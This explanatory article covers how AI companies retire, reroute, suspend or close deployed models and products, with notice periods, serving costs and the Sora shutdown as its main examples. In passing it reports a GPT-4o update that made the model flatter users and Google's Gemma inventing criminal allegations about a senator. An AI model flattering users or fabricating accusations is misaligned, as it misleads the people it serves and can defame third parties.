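# Why and how AI companies withdraw deployed products and models

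## What counts as withdrawing an AI product or model?

Withdrawing a deployed AI model, product or feature means making it unavailable to some or all of its users. This happens often. Anthropic retired thirteen versions of its Claude models between July 2025 and the end of November 2026, according to the dates in *Model deprecations*, its public list for customers. Most removals of this kind follow a published timetable, roughly as software companies end support for old versions. A few happen within days or hours because a model has misbehaved or a government has objected.

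### Models, weights and products

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training on very many examples. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and suitable computer chips can run it. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". Every answer uses some chip time, so keeping an old model available has a continuing cost.

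Most people use AI models through a product or service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Businesses mostly reach models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and get answers back, so a shop's customer-service chatbot may be an OpenAI model under the shop's name. Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models and can set their own dates for retiring them. Anthropic warns customers that Amazon does this on Bedrock and that Google does it for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud.

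In all these arrangements the weights sit on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and the company withdraws the model by no longer answering requests to it. On Anthropic's own API, a request to a retired Claude model returns error 404, the code for a missing web page. By contrast, a program that depends on an abandoned software library can usually keep using its own copy of the old version for years. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source projects cope with retirements, points out that the customer of a hosted model has no copy to keep, so every request fails on the shutdown date.

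Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek release some models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, and they cannot shut these models down afterward. A July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that such developers cannot rescind access to the weights. A hosting site like Hugging Face can delete the files, which deters casual users, but people who already have a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to list what a company can do about a dangerous model after release, leaves out open models because the restrictions it lists would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

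Customers cannot always tell which hosted model they are using. A snapshot is a fixed version with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5-mini, is a name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI recorded a change to the model behind the alias "chat-latest" and promised more such changes. Software that calls "chat-latest" keeps working after each change, with no error message, although the model that used to answer has been replaced. After receiving a shutdown notice, one developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Clarification needed*, whether the company was ending only the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini or the whole family. OpenAI lists both the snapshot and the gpt-5-mini alias for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

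### The forms a withdrawal can take

Scheduled retirement is the routine form of withdrawal. The company announces that a model is deprecated, meaning it still works but has an end date, and ends access on that date. OpenAI calls this last step shutdown. Anthropic, for example, told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. The notice period between announcement and retirement varies by company and kind of model.

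A rollback replaces a faulty update with the previous version, as when OpenAI undid an April 2025 update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter users. In a suspension, the company blocks access but intends to restore it later. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data.

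Some withdrawals are partial. A company may remove one feature, as when OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI agents, but kept the related ChatKit available. A company may also restrict a service to some of its users. OpenAI has been phasing out self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, one group at a time. Organisations that had never used it lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027, but models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

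A company can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut much of its supply of Claude to Windsurf, an AI coding start-up, while other customers kept buying the same models. The most extreme form of withdrawal is closing a whole product. OpenAI ended the app and website of Sora, its video generator, on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

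The EU AI Act defines some of these words more narrowly. Under *Article 3*, a "withdrawal" keeps an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a "recall" returns, takes out of service or disables a system that its deployers (the organisations using it) already have. Under these definitions, switching off a hosted model that businesses rely on looks more like a recall. Journalists tend to use "recall" for almost any forced removal.

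Some measures stop short of withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues put full shutdown at the end of a range that includes blocking particular users, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering outputs and forbidding high-stakes uses. Caps and filters mostly leave the product available to its users. The line between restriction and withdrawal is blurry, though, because a filter that blocks every request on a subject effectively removes a function.

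Holding back an unreleased model differs in kind from withdrawing a deployed one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its launch, as Reuters reported in September 2026, no customer lost a product they were using. People form habits and build software around a deployed model, which makes it harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. They worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many applications needed it.

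### Gone from the app, still on sale

A company can remove a model from one product and keep it in others, so whether the model counts as withdrawn depends on the product. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but its announcement said the API was not changing at that time (OpenAI, 2026). Business, enterprise and education customers could still use the model in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of the chatbot, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Two GPT-4o snapshots available to developers through the API have a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, eleven months after ordinary ChatGPT subscribers lost the model.

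Shutdown is not always final. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. "Retired" therefore means that the company has ended its standard offer of the model, not necessarily that it has deleted the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models for the long term.

### Why companies withdraw things, and how one could tell

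Companies' reasons for withdrawing a product or model fall into four groups. The first is cost and strategy, which covers ordinary commercial motives such as scarce chips, low use, a newer product to promote, or unwillingness to supply a competitor. The second is misbehaviour or misuse, where the model has produced something harmful or embarrassing, or people have used it to cause harm. The third is legal or government pressure, which ranges from a formal order to a lawsuit or a senator's letter. The fourth is safety, in the narrower sense common among AI researchers, which concerns severe harms that a model's abilities might make possible, such as help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over the model. Safety concerns can justify withdrawing a model before any harm has occurred.

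A company's stated reason for withdrawing a model may not be the deciding one. Anthropic opens its list of deprecations by saying that it retires older models as "safer and more capable models" launch. Further down the page, it says it does so "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI's list has nearly the same opening, but the company has given other reasons elsewhere. OpenAI (2023) linked the retirement of some older models to its efforts to "optimize our compute capacity". In an email to developers, which a user of its forum reproduced under the title *Deprecation notice* (2026), the company cited improving reliability and simplifying the choice of model.

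All of these statements can be true. The newer model may well be safer, and the company may also want the old one's chips. The deciding factor is the one without which the company would have kept the model in service. Public announcements seldom make this clear, and companies have good cause to give the mildest true explanation. If a company admits that a harmful answer led to the removal, a person suing over that answer can quote the admission. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the things that discourage companies from withdrawing a model, and the same risks probably influence how companies explain a withdrawal. Sometimes there is no single hidden reason, because lawyers, engineers and finance staff can all want the same removal on different grounds.

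Outsiders have to infer a company's reasons for retiring a model from indirect evidence, and timing is the easiest to check. A retirement with months of notice and a named replacement looks routine. OpenAI's rules support that reading, because the company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". If a model gets the full notice, OpenAI did not use that exception, and another six months of sales would be hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

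Removal within hours of a complaint suggests the opposite, as with Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within hours of the letter, as Ars Technica reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. Google's public explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, was that it acted "to prevent confusion" because AI Studio is a tool for developers. According to a follow-up letter from Blackburn, however, Google told her that the removal was a way to mitigate the risk. Her office published the letter in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

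The timing makes it hard to believe that the letter played no part. Developers could still call Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights, so Google evidently did not consider the model too dangerous to make available. The timing and the continued access are easier to explain if Google made the model harder for the public to reach because of pressure over a visible failure, rather than because of "confusion" or safety in the strict sense.

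Which customers lose access can also indicate a company's motive. Anthropic first said it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. But Windsurf's chief executive said the company had offered to pay for full capacity, and a general chip shortage does not explain why Anthropic chose this customer in particular. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed that the main reason was the news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, though he also cited limited computing resources. An executive's admission of a less flattering motive than the official one is among the best public evidence available.

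Whether and how a product returns can also indicate why it was withdrawn. If it returns with a repair, the company probably withdrew it because of the fault. If it returns unchanged after an order lapses, the order was probably the reason. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 after complaints from paying subscribers, which suggests that it had removed the model for product-planning reasons and not because it thought the model unfit for use. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, which makes much more sense if the obstacle is capacity than if the company considers those models unsafe.

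Internal documents and correspondence would show why a company withdrew a product in most cases, but they rarely become public except through lawsuits, official inquiries and leaks. Without them, the best available test is whether independent pieces of evidence point to the same reason. For Sora, they largely point to high computing costs and weak returns. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted the resources for more profitable work. Legal pressure seems a less likely reason. Copyright holders objected soon after the app's launch in September 2025, but OpenAI announced the closure some six months later, after Disney had agreed to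 license more than 200 of its characters for use in OpenAI's videos. The closure also ended that deal, so OpenAI gave up the licence and a promised investment of $1 billion.

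## How does a company retire a model on a schedule?

For customers, a scheduled retirement begins when the provider changes a model's label in its documentation. Anthropic sorts its models into four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. OpenAI has three stages: active, deprecated and shutdown. According to the summer 2026 version of its *Deprecations*, OpenAI also still used a "legacy" tag to hint that developers should switch to another model.

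Companies apply these labels rather loosely. Anthropic's current list has no legacy models, so its models apparently go straight from active to deprecated. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 without setting a retirement date. Google's use of "deprecated" varies more. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of Google's deprecations page, defined the word as an announcement that support is ending and shutdown will follow soon. But on 6 October 2026 Google deprecated an image model with no shutdown date, and two days later it deprecated two text models whose requests it was already sending to other models.

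### Notice and replacement

OpenAI and Anthropic both announce retirements on a web page and by email to customers who are using the model. Anthropic emails customers of its own API and tells those who use a cloud platform to look up the dates themselves. Anthropic's customers can also download a breakdown of their usage by model to find out which models they depend on. OpenAI's API includes the shutdown date in a model's details, so a program can check for it.

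The notices sometimes contain mistakes. OpenAI's email of April 2026, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, listed text-embedding-3-small, a widely used search model that OpenAI was not retiring. It also gave an October shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI had already shut down in March. A speech model also disappeared from OpenAI's web page of planned retirements, and users hoped OpenAI would keep it, but it later reappeared on the page.

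A notice normally names a replacement, though OpenAI recommended none for the video model Sora 2. The recommendation can change before the old model shuts down. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers of GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Some replacements are also close to retirement. The summer version of OpenAI's page offered GPT-5 mini as one option for customers of four old models that would shut down on 28 September 2026. By then OpenAI had already scheduled GPT-5 mini to shut down on 11 December, so customers who chose it would have had to move again within eleven weeks of the September shutdown.

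### An error message or a different model

On the retirement date, the provider either rejects requests for the old model or passes them to another one. Anthropic's API rejects them with the 404 error described earlier, and OpenAI's standard API also rejects them. Google used to reject requests for its main models after retiring them. It shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026, and *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* includes a developer's log from 18 June that shows a 404 error for one of them.

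Google has rerouted requests for some preview models, which are early versions offered for testing. In June 2025, for example, it redirected requests for two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the finished model. By October 2026 it was also rerouting requests for generally available models. In its release notes for 8 October, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

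The most consequential change came on 1 December 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google charges the new model's prices for these requests. The replacements reject some settings that the old models accepted, such as those that control how random the output is, so a program that uses those settings may still get an error. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports a warning from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, that some requests would return error 400, the code for a badly formed request.

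Whether a rerouted request costs more depends on its shape. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length, according to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of December 2026, so the switch at first makes requests cheaper. From 1 January 2027 the prices double to $1.50 and $7.50. A request with *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens will then cost more than before if

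1.50*I* + 7.50*O* > 1.25*I* + 10*O*, which simplifies to *I* > 10*O*.

So a program that summarizes long documents in a sentence will cost more to run, and one that writes long replies to short questions will cost less. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they may not, because newer models often produce hidden reasoning that Google bills as output. In *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a developer blamed such reasoning, along with higher prices, for a sudden jump in costs after Google pointed an alias to Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. The claim about higher prices is doubtful, since Google described 3.6 Flash as cheaper than 3.5 Flash, which the alias had pointed to since May.

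Firerun argues that silently rerouting requests to another model is worse for developers than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. This seems right for developers who have tested one particular model for a delicate task, but less convincing for a small business whose chatbot would otherwise have stopped working on 1 December. Rerouting also does less damage when the two models are closely related. Google plans to send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. The two models accept the same settings and cost the same per token, although Carbon may use more tokens on hard problems.

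### How much warning customers get

OpenAI's six-month minimum applies only to generally available models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as the Codex versions made for programming. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against building important software on them.

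OpenAI can change these rules, and has done so. In the summer of 2026, its three-month category did not include image generators, and it had just given older image models six months' notice. It later added image generators to that category and, on 10 November, gave GPT-Image-2 three months' notice. A customer who had adopted GPT-Image-2 in July could reasonably have expected six.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It used to give much longer notice, such as the roughly six months it gave for both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

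Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. This guarantees customers a minimum period of availability in addition to the notice period. Once the date has passed, they are guaranteed only the 60 days' notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still recommends it as the replacement for three older Haiku and Instant models or families.

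Google has relied mainly on "earliest" dates of this kind. In mid-2025 its cloud division planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, a year after its release. By spring 2026 Google had changed the date to "not before October 16, 2026". On 18 September it told users of the Gemini API, its separate service for developers, that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November it gave those users 29 days' notice of the models' retirement. Customers kept the model longer than Google had first planned, but had less time to prepare than OpenAI or Anthropic would normally have given them.

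Some users got less notice. Gemini 4 Argon's users have two weeks between the deprecation notice and the reroute, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's release notes announced the deprecation and the reroute on the same day. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, users reported 404 errors from a model they thought they could still use. Google kept serving that model to other customers, so the errors may have come from limits on particular accounts.

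### Cloud resellers and fine-tuned models

The dates can also depend on where a customer bought the model. Anthropic's dates apply where it operates the service itself, including on Microsoft Foundry and a second service on Amazon's cloud, but Claude on Amazon Bedrock can have different dates. This is probably because a reseller that runs the model has to decide for itself how long to reserve chips for it, and has its own commitments to customers.

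A reseller may retire a model earlier than its developer does. Microsoft retired standard deployments of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and kept some other deployment types, including reserved capacity, until 1 October. OpenAI's API will offer the same snapshot until January 2027. A single company can also have two schedules for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked why Google listed no shutdown date for the model on the Gemini API but listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on its cloud platform.

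When a company retires a base model, it normally also retires the models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights, and providers often store only the adjustments, which are unusable without the base model. To keep one customer's version available, the provider would have to keep the base model too.

Companies have some choice, though, about whether to retire a base model and its fine-tuned versions together. A developer's table in *Deprecation notice* shows that OpenAI closed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo to ordinary users in September 2024 but let customers run fine-tuned versions of it until October 2026. OpenAI must have either kept some form of the base model running for those two years or stored each fine-tuned version as a complete model.

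### Are models being retired sooner?

A model's life in service runs from its release to its retirement. The date in a model's name is a poor substitute for the release date, because it usually marks a version and can be weeks earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 has 1 November 2025 in its name, but Anthropic released it on 24 November. The table below combines release dates with the notice and retirement dates that Anthropic published.

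| Model | Released | Retired | Life in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
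| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 14 months | 60 days |

Anthropic has retired models sooner since the Claude 3 generation, and the lifespan of its longest-lived models has fallen by roughly half. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 768 days, while Opus 4.1 lasted 365 and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 427. Lifespans are no longer falling, as models released in 2025 have mostly lasted 12 to 14 months and the two most recently given retirement dates are at the upper end of that range.

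Model lifespans have fallen more steeply at OpenAI. Going by the dates on endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support, GPT-4 was available for 43 months. GPT-4o will have been available for 32 months when its last snapshots close, and GPT-5 for 16. OpenAI has shut down some specialised models much sooner, such as GPT-5.3 Chat after five months.

These comparisons exaggerate the trend somewhat because they don't yet count the longer-lived models released in 2026, which are still running. Any model released that year and already retired must have had a short life. OpenAI has not announced an end date for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, or for a text-search model from 2022. The problem is smaller for Anthropic, which has retired or set a retirement date for every model it released up to November 2025 except Haiku 4.5.

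Google now withdraws some models much sooner than it used to. Its older models lasted a year or more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted over 17 months. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for 56 days, less than the notice period Anthropic promises, although Google had advertised an introductory price for it that was meant to run until the end of the year. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted 63 days. Rerouting probably makes it easier for Google to withdraw models this quickly, because most customers' software keeps running and Google can treat a new model as an update to the old one.

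### The short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI gave developers three months' notice for some of its older general-purpose models, despite its promise of six. On 14 October 2026, it told them it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027. Under the six-month rule, the earliest date would have been 14 April. The January date still stood on 4 December, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) included it in a checklist for website owners.

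The rule predates the notice about GPT-4o by at least two months. It was already in the summer version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which dates from between 23 July and 10 August. OpenAI had also been following it. In June it gave the GPT-5 models the full six months' notice, including GPT-5 mini and the even smaller GPT-5 nano, so small size alone does not make a model a specialised variant. OpenAI's examples of specialised variants are chat, Codex and deep-research versions, and none of the four models resembles those.

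OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the shorter period. It has not said that its exception for safety or compliance concerns applied to these models, and the short notice is not evidence that it did. Other notices from the same month do not show a consistent policy either. On 1 October, OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised variant for which it had promised only three, and about three months' notice for some older speech models.

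By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it had told users that it would give "advance notice" of any later retirement from the API. It kept that promise, which didn't specify how much notice it would give. But it broke its more specific promise, unless the safety or compliance exception applied.

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their AI plug-ins might be running on GPT-4o mini without their knowledge. The short notice is harder on customers with fine-tuned versions. According to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, the models in this group were the only ones that customers could still fine-tune after the October shutdowns. A model that a customer trains just before OpenAI ends new fine-tuning on 6 January 2027 would run for about eight days.

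## Why do cost and strategy end AI models and products?

A hosted model costs its provider money even when hardly anyone uses it. To answer requests promptly, the provider has to keep the model's weights loaded in its chips' memory, and a large model takes up several chips. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between models, notes that a model this large leaves no room on those chips for a second one.

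### Paying for idle chips

Providers also keep spare copies of a model running. *MOLT* (2026), a study of the memory that chips leave unused, reports that demand rises during working hours and falls at night, and that starting an extra copy takes minutes. If a provider added copies only once its chips were full, customers would have to wait, so one cloud platform aims by default to keep its chips only 60% busy. When demand falls, the provider can remove only whole copies, and an unpopular model still needs at least one. A copy can also take up more memory than it uses. In one deployment that *MOLT* describes, users' requests needed more memory than a single chip had free, so each copy took two chips and left 32 to 44 GiB unused on each chip (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte).

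The effect of low traffic is easiest to see in the cost of a single request:

cost per request = cost of reserved chips per hour ÷ requests per hour

Suppose, for illustration, that a model fills eight chips, that the provider runs six copies in different data centres, and that each chip costs $3 an hour. The 48 chips cost $144 an hour, or about $1.26 million a year, whatever the traffic. Each request costs about a seventh of a cent at 100,000 requests an hour, but $1.44 at 100 requests an hour. If the average request brings in two cents, the provider needs 7,200 an hour just to pay for the chips. It could cut back to one copy for about $210,000 a year, but a single fault could then take the model offline.

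When chips are scarce, running a model on them costs a company more than the price of the chips, because it could be earning more by using them elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for a $200 ChatGPT subscription because demand for its new model Astra had strained its systems (Osmonbekov, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, 2026). The company had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023 and still didn't have enough. A company turning away customers has a strong reason to take chips from a model that few people use.

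Retiring a model doesn't free all of its chips, though, since most of its users will switch to the replacement. The saving comes mainly from capacity that was sitting idle. If the 48 chips in the example are 3% busy, and the newer model is equally efficient, moving the work takes up about one and a half chips and frees the rest. If they are 60% busy, the move frees far fewer. Cost is therefore a strong reason to retire little-used models but a rather weak reason to retire popular ones, unless the replacement is much cheaper to run.

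Each model also takes up staff time, and most of this work doesn't shrink when the model is used less. Engineers keep changing the software that runs models, for instance to support new chips or close security holes, and any of these changes can break an old model. Safety staff have to watch for misuse of every available model, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) may work on one and fail on another. Support staff have to answer questions about each model.

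### Does every extra model cost as much as the last?

Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grows "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Each additional model therefore adds about as much cost and complexity as the one before. Anthropic doesn't say how much that is, so outsiders can't tell whether serving one more model is a serious expense or a negligible one.

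Anthropic's public list showed 18 models in service at the start of December 2026. If it had kept the 13 it had retired since July 2025, it would have been serving 31. The part of its costs that depends on the number of models would then have been about 70% higher, assuming that part rises in proportion to the number of models and the models cost similar amounts.

The claim is plausible for ordinary commercial service, in which every model needs its own chips, spare copies and tests. It could also be compatible with OpenAI's much longer list. In early December, about thirty entries on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns still had future dates, more than Anthropic's entire range, and OpenAI was running its active models as well. Many of the thirty are speech models, which are probably small and need few chips. OpenAI could also be paying a roughly linear cost and be willing to spend more.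 The list does show that a large company can keep dozens of old models running for a while, so when it has to stop depends partly on how much it chooses to spend.

OpenAI has been reducing the number of models it offers. On one day in April 2026 it announced shutdown dates for more than twenty models, and in an earlier round it had cited "declining usage". In May it gave a similar reason for retiring two little-used models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, it wanted to "better serve our newer, most capable models". Removing o3 from ChatGPT could reduce the number of copies OpenAI had to run, but it still needed at least one because o3 stayed on the API until December. OpenAI had closed GPT-4.5 to API developers in July 2025 but kept it for paying ChatGPT users for almost another year.

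OpenAI will consider giving some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A customer who reserves chips pays for them whether they are busy or idle, so the customer takes on the risk of low traffic from OpenAI. This suggests that the obstacle to keeping many old models is who pays for them. OpenAI would be unlikely to make such an offer for a model it thought too dangerous to run.

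A provider can also avoid most of the idle time by keeping a model's weights in storage, copying them onto free chips when a request arrives, and clearing them off afterwards. The main drawback is the delay, since loading a model can tie up chips for several seconds to minutes, according to *SageServe* (2025), a study of language models in cloud data centres.

Engineers have found ways to shorten the wait, but these have drawbacks. The system in *WarmServe* (2025) loads the weights of several models onto one chip in advance, so that any of them can start quickly. But a large model needs all its chips to be free, so giving one chip to a busy model can stop several preloaded models from starting. *PhOSv1* (2026) describes models that "sleep" on a chip until someone needs them. Their set-up data takes memory from the running model and can cut the amount of work it does by up to 54%. However,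 models can share much of this data because it is similar from one to another, with up to 99% similarity between two popular models.

The savings could be large. If researchers used the eight-chip model from the earlier example twenty times a day, for twelve minutes each time including loading, the chips would cost $96 a day at the same $3 per chip per hour. That is about $35,000 a year, compared with $1.26 million for six permanent copies. The researchers would have to wait for their first answer, and the provider would need eight free chips whenever one of them sent a request. Such delays would be acceptable for research on the history of AI, but not for a shop's customer-service chatbot.

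Anthropic made an exception to full retirement for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chat service and, by request, on the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the claim about linear costs and does not promise to do the same for other models. The claim therefore seems sound for models that must answer everyone immediately, but much less sound for slower or more limited access. Anthropic appears to accept this, since it describes retirement as "currently" necessary and says it is exploring ways to keep selected models available as costs fall.

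Commercial strategy, like cost, gives companies a reason to retire models. A shorter list of models is easier for customers to choose from, and each retirement moves customers to a model the company would rather sell. The company risks little if most of them accept the replacement instead of leaving.

### The closure of Sora

Unlike a neglected language model, Sora was expensive because it was popular, since every video it generated took up chip time. OpenAI launched the app on 30 September 2025 as a social network for short AI-generated videos that could feature users and their friends. Sherwood News reported that it reached a million downloads in five days, though it was open only to invited iPhone users. Within weeks Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, called the economics "completely unsustainable" in a post quoted by the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

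The best-known figure for the app's losses, about $1 million a day, comes from one unnamed source in Jin and Toonkel's Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has not published accounts for the app that would confirm it. The same article reports that the app had about a million users at its peak and fewer than 500,000 later. If the loss was still $1 million a day by then, OpenAI was losing at least $2 per user per day.

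Sources agree that interest in Sora fell but measure the fall differently. Appfigures estimated 3.2 million app downloads in November 2025, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The 45% fall that Axios and others reported is the drop from December to January. Downloads fell by more than 60% from their November peak to January, and IBTimes UK reports about 1.1 million for February. The decline began earlier on iPhones, and November's total was higher than October's only because OpenAI had released an Android version.

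Estimates of Sora's user numbers seem to differ even more. The Journal reported fewer than 500,000 users, while Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. The two figures are compatible if the Journal's is a daily count, as Kotaku interprets it. In that case, only about a tenth of Sora's monthly users would have opened it on a typical day, which is poor for an app meant to compete with TikTok.

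Falling use should have reduced the cost of generating videos, so it doesn't explain the closure the way it explains the retirement of an idle model. But it removed the main reason to accept losses, which was the hope of a large audience later. Meanwhile, OpenAI had more profitable uses for the chips. It was falling behind Anthropic in coding tools and business products, and Jin and Toonkel report that it needed computing capacity for a new model, code-named Spud, that would power its own versions of these products. The week before the closure, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff that the company was pausing all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

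The decision seems to have come suddenly. OpenAI added longer videos and higher resolution to the Sora API on 12 March 2026 and a video editor to the app on 19 March, as TechInformed noted. On 24 March it announced that it was closing both the app and the API. It also cancelled the training of a new video model and dropped its plan to offer video inside ChatGPT. The Sora team moved to research on simulating the physical world for robotics. OpenAI let customers spend their leftover Sora credits on Codex, its coding product, according to its help page.

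Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave "a lack of compute" as the reason in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. Executives have an incentive to give this explanation, because a shortage of chips suggests strong demand for their other products. But here the reporting from inside the company, the cancelled training and the Sora team's new work all support it. The Decoder thought poor growth was probably the deciding factor. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a shortage forces a company to rank its products and Sora's falling numbers put it near the bottom.

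OpenAI gave up the Disney deal, with its promised $1 billion, to free those chips. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, according to Jin and Toonkel. A source told Axios that the deal had not yet brought in any money. It also included no cash fee for using Disney's characters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI therefore had no payment to return, but it lost a company that had agreed to become a major customer.

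### Did complaints about deepfakes and copyright play a part?

OpenAI did change Sora in response to complaints. Users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and other public figures doing outlandish things. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted such videos only after families' estates and an actors' union protested. OpenAI also gave film studios more control over their characters. Some of its employees had also worried about the app's safety and its effect on the company's reputation.

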